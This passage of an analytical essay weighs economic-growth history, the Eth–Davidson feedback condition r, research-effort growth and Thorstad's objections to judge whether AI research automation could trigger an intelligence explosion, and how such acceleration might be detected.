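The population record supports the second reason. In Kremer's figures, the number of humans and their ancestors rose from 125,000 a million years ago to 4 million in 10,000 BCE, or one doubling every 200,000 years. Growth sped up after 10,000 BCE, when brains had stopped getting bigger, so large brains evidently didn't produce fast growth on their own.

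Vinding uses this history to distinguish intelligence as an individual's cognitive ability from intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which also depends on tools, institutions and other people. Some groups who lived more than 20,000 years ago may have had brains 15 to 20 percent larger than today's average. World output has grown about 46,000-fold since 10,000 BCE in Roodman's series, so nearly all the increase came from intelligence in the broader sense. Vinding concludes that individual ability is one of many things that limit growth. He adds that computers have been far better than people at arithmetic since around 1950, yet growth has been slowing since the 1960s.

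The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. If individual ability has hardly changed for 12,000 years, it can't explain why growth accelerated, but we also can't tell from the record what would happen if it rose. Differences between living people suggest that ability matters a good deal. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that exceptional researchers in some fields are hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues, although their brains and schooling are only modestly different. Part of that gap may come from better laboratories and the advantages of early success.

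History is therefore a better guide to AI that adds minds of roughly human ability than to AI that is much more able than people. World population, and with it the number of possible inventors, has risen about ninefold since 1800, though that took more than two centuries. What one mind can do has not increased by a comparable amount.

### A further step or a break

Christiano sees AI as another, faster step in the hyperbolic growth of the past, and he expects it to raise the growth rate without a sudden jump. He argues that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology slightly earlier. Before anyone has AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, many companies should have AI that makes it grow twice as fast, and they would have strong commercial reasons to use it.

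The past trend also includes many gains in research ability, since writing, printing and scientific method all made people better at finding and sharing ideas. Jones's simulation needed a 245-fold rise in inventiveness, beyond the effects of population and past knowledge, to reproduce the record. A hyperbola fitted to that record already includes the effects of these inventions, so assuming that growth will accelerate along the old curve and that AI will then multiply it by ten would be double counting. The economy may need AI just to stay on the curve. A tenfold gain that arrived gradually, while output rose 66-fold, would be exactly on trend.

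One argument for a break from the trend is that growth did not accelerate over the past half-century. Another is that a new acceleration would have a different cause, since children took twenty years to grow up and become inventors, whereas a company can copy AI software in minutes. AI Impacts replies that all software is easy to copy, and that new software normally replaces something only slightly worse, so copying makes an existing jump larger but doesn't create one.

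In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, made a different argument for a break from the trend. Throughout history, technology has hardly improved the human brains that develop it, but AI that did AI research would make AI better at doing that research. He thought such a process would either stop quickly or go extremely fast, and that steady growth in between would take an unlikely coincidence.

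Both sides could be right, one about the mechanism and the other about the speed. If AI adds minds, and more minds produce more ideas, the mechanism is the one Kremer described. But a tenfold rise in growth within a few years would be faster than anything in the record, and would look close to normal only on Roodman's original curve. Yudkowsky's argument is about a continuing process, which has very different effects from a single gain.

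### When one gain leads to the next

MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that most new technologies multiply what researchers can do only once, at best. A better microscope speeds up biology, but biology doesn't then produce a microscope better by the same factor. In a feedback loop, each improvement must cause another that is at least as large or arrives sooner.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work out the condition for AI software. They imagine AI that can do all the research needed to improve AI, running on a fixed number of computers. At first the computers can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers.

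If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even as the number of researchers grows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it is finished in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. In the equations, software then becomes infinitely good after eight months.

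Eth and Davidson summarise this with r, the number of times software doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of successive doublings, if the first takes a month |
| --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days |
| 1 | 30 days each |
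| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days |

Even with an r of 0.7, software becomes about 30 times as good in under a year before progress becomes very slow. A short burst of extremely fast progress would therefore be consistent with a one-time gain.

Without duplicated work, r equals ρ, the return to research in Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, which is about 0.3 for the American economy and 5 for computer chips. Like the world economy, a software loop has a scale exponent, B = 1 − 1/r. An r of 2.2 would match Roodman's B of 0.55. Each doubling of software would then speed up its growth by as much as each doubling of the world economy did over 12,000 years. The loop would be much faster because its first doubling would take about a month, while the economy now takes about twenty years to double.

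For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite a central estimate of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They raise their guess to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out new abilities and some methods of improving a finished model. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers in the loop wouldn't have the ever larger computers that past researchers used to test their ideas. This range includes values well below and well above 1, so it doesn't settle whether there would be a loop. Eth and Davidson consider a loop at least decently likely, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance at roughly even.

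Training new systems might also slow the loop, since it can take months. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay acceleration but not prevent it, because better software can also shorten training. For example, if software became 30 times as efficient to train, developers could train a system ten times as large in a third of the time.

### Growing research effort without a loop

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology could advance very fast even if AI software never improves itself in a loop. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They estimated in 2025 that AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, because running a system of given ability became ten times cheaper each year and the computing power available for running AI grew 2.5-fold. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does little of the research, but once AI does as much as people,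 the total grows at nearly the AI rate.

They calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of technological progress in that time. Their model accounts for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. In their conservative case, effort grows fivefold a year for ten years after AI matches human researchers, or about ten million-fold in total. They think this would produce as much progress as more than three hundred years at today's rate.

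In the semi-endogenous model's worked example, a single tenfold rise in research effort produces 50 years of progress in the first decade, and producing a century of progress in that time would take a 55-fold rise. Growth then fades in both cases. But if the number of researchers doubled every year, technology with a β of 3 would settle at a growth rate of about 23 percent a year for as long as the doubling continued. When research effort stopped growing, the growth rate would fall as it does after a single gain. Continued growth in research effort can therefore produce decades of fast progress without self-sustaining acceleration.

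The calculation assumes that AI thinking can substitute for every input to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment by raising the required increase from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten million. But if experiments are a weak link, even unlimited thinking might only double research output, as unlimited office work did in the earlier example. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer this better with their other points than with the extra factor of ten. Mathematics and computer science need few experiments, simulations can sometimes replace them, and abundant thinking could make each experiment much more informative.

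### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may reach roughly human ability, and questions only the growth that is supposed to follow. He thinks such growth is so unusual that only extraordinary evidence would make it credible. In one model he criticises, from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

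How unusual this is depends partly on the baseline, since someone who thinks accelerating growth has been normal for thousands of years will need less persuading. Thorstad replies that acceleration tends to end. He cites von Foerster's population formula, which also described a real trend until it stopped.

He then argues that good ideas become harder to find, even for AI, because the difficulty lies in the problems, not the researchers. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies got over forty new medicines for each billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Eth and Davidson accept that ideas get harder to find, but their condition compares that effect with the growing number of AI researchers, so falling research productivity rules out a loop only if r is below 1.

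Thorstad replies that a high r during some years of AI research can't show that r will stay high while AI improves a thousandfold, especially if r was measured while easy improvements were still available. Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall to zero, but they expect the limit to be far off, partly because AI systems use much more computation to learn than a human brain does, roughly 100,000 times as much by one measure that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite. Neither side can measure r at levels of ability that no system has reached.

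Thorstad's next objections are bottlenecks and physical limits. If nine tenths of a program's work becomes instant and the rest doesn't change, the program runs only ten times as fast. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and better chips need new factories and more energy. These are strong objections to growth over many orders of magnitude, but they don't rule out a tenfold gain.

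Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Performance in chess and Go, weather prediction and protein folding improved only linearly while the computing power behind it grew exponentially. The chess and Go comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because players' ratings are on a logarithmic scale. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in those odds. But he is right that nobody has shown which of these scales matters for the ability to do research.

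He also concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His argument therefore applies mainly to a long-running loop, and much less to a one-time gain. A loop that ended early would also affect the rest of the economy as a one-time gain would. If software improved a thousandfold before r fell below 1, and research effort rose by the same factor, technology in the semi-endogenous model would become ten times as advanced and then return to its old growth rate.

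### How to tell whether AI is speeding up AI research

Fast progress in AI is not by itself evidence of a loop. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Eth and Davidson cite. Over that period, companies also hired many more researchers and gave them much larger computers, and either change could have produced the progress without help from AI.

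Estimating r requires comparing the growth of software with the growth of all its inputs. If software doubles every six months and research effort every twelve, r appears to be 2. But if half of the improvement came from larger computers, r is only 1, and progress would not accelerate with a fixed number of computers. The number of human researchers also becomes a worse measure of effort as AI does more of the work. If AI tools have doubled what each researcher gets done, counting people leaves out half of the research effort and makes r look higher than it is.

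Comparing the lengths of successive doublings is a more direct test once AI does all of the research. In the table above, the second doubling takes 41 days if r is 0.7 and 19 days if r is 3. Real improvements would come at irregular intervals, so a few short doublings could be due to chance. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) therefore treats the timing of an intelligence explosion as random, and works out limits on how well anyone could detect one from a fixed amount of data. Eth and Davidson want AI companies to measure their software progress continuously and report it to trusted outsiders, because the doublings could become very short before any effect showed up in world economic growth.
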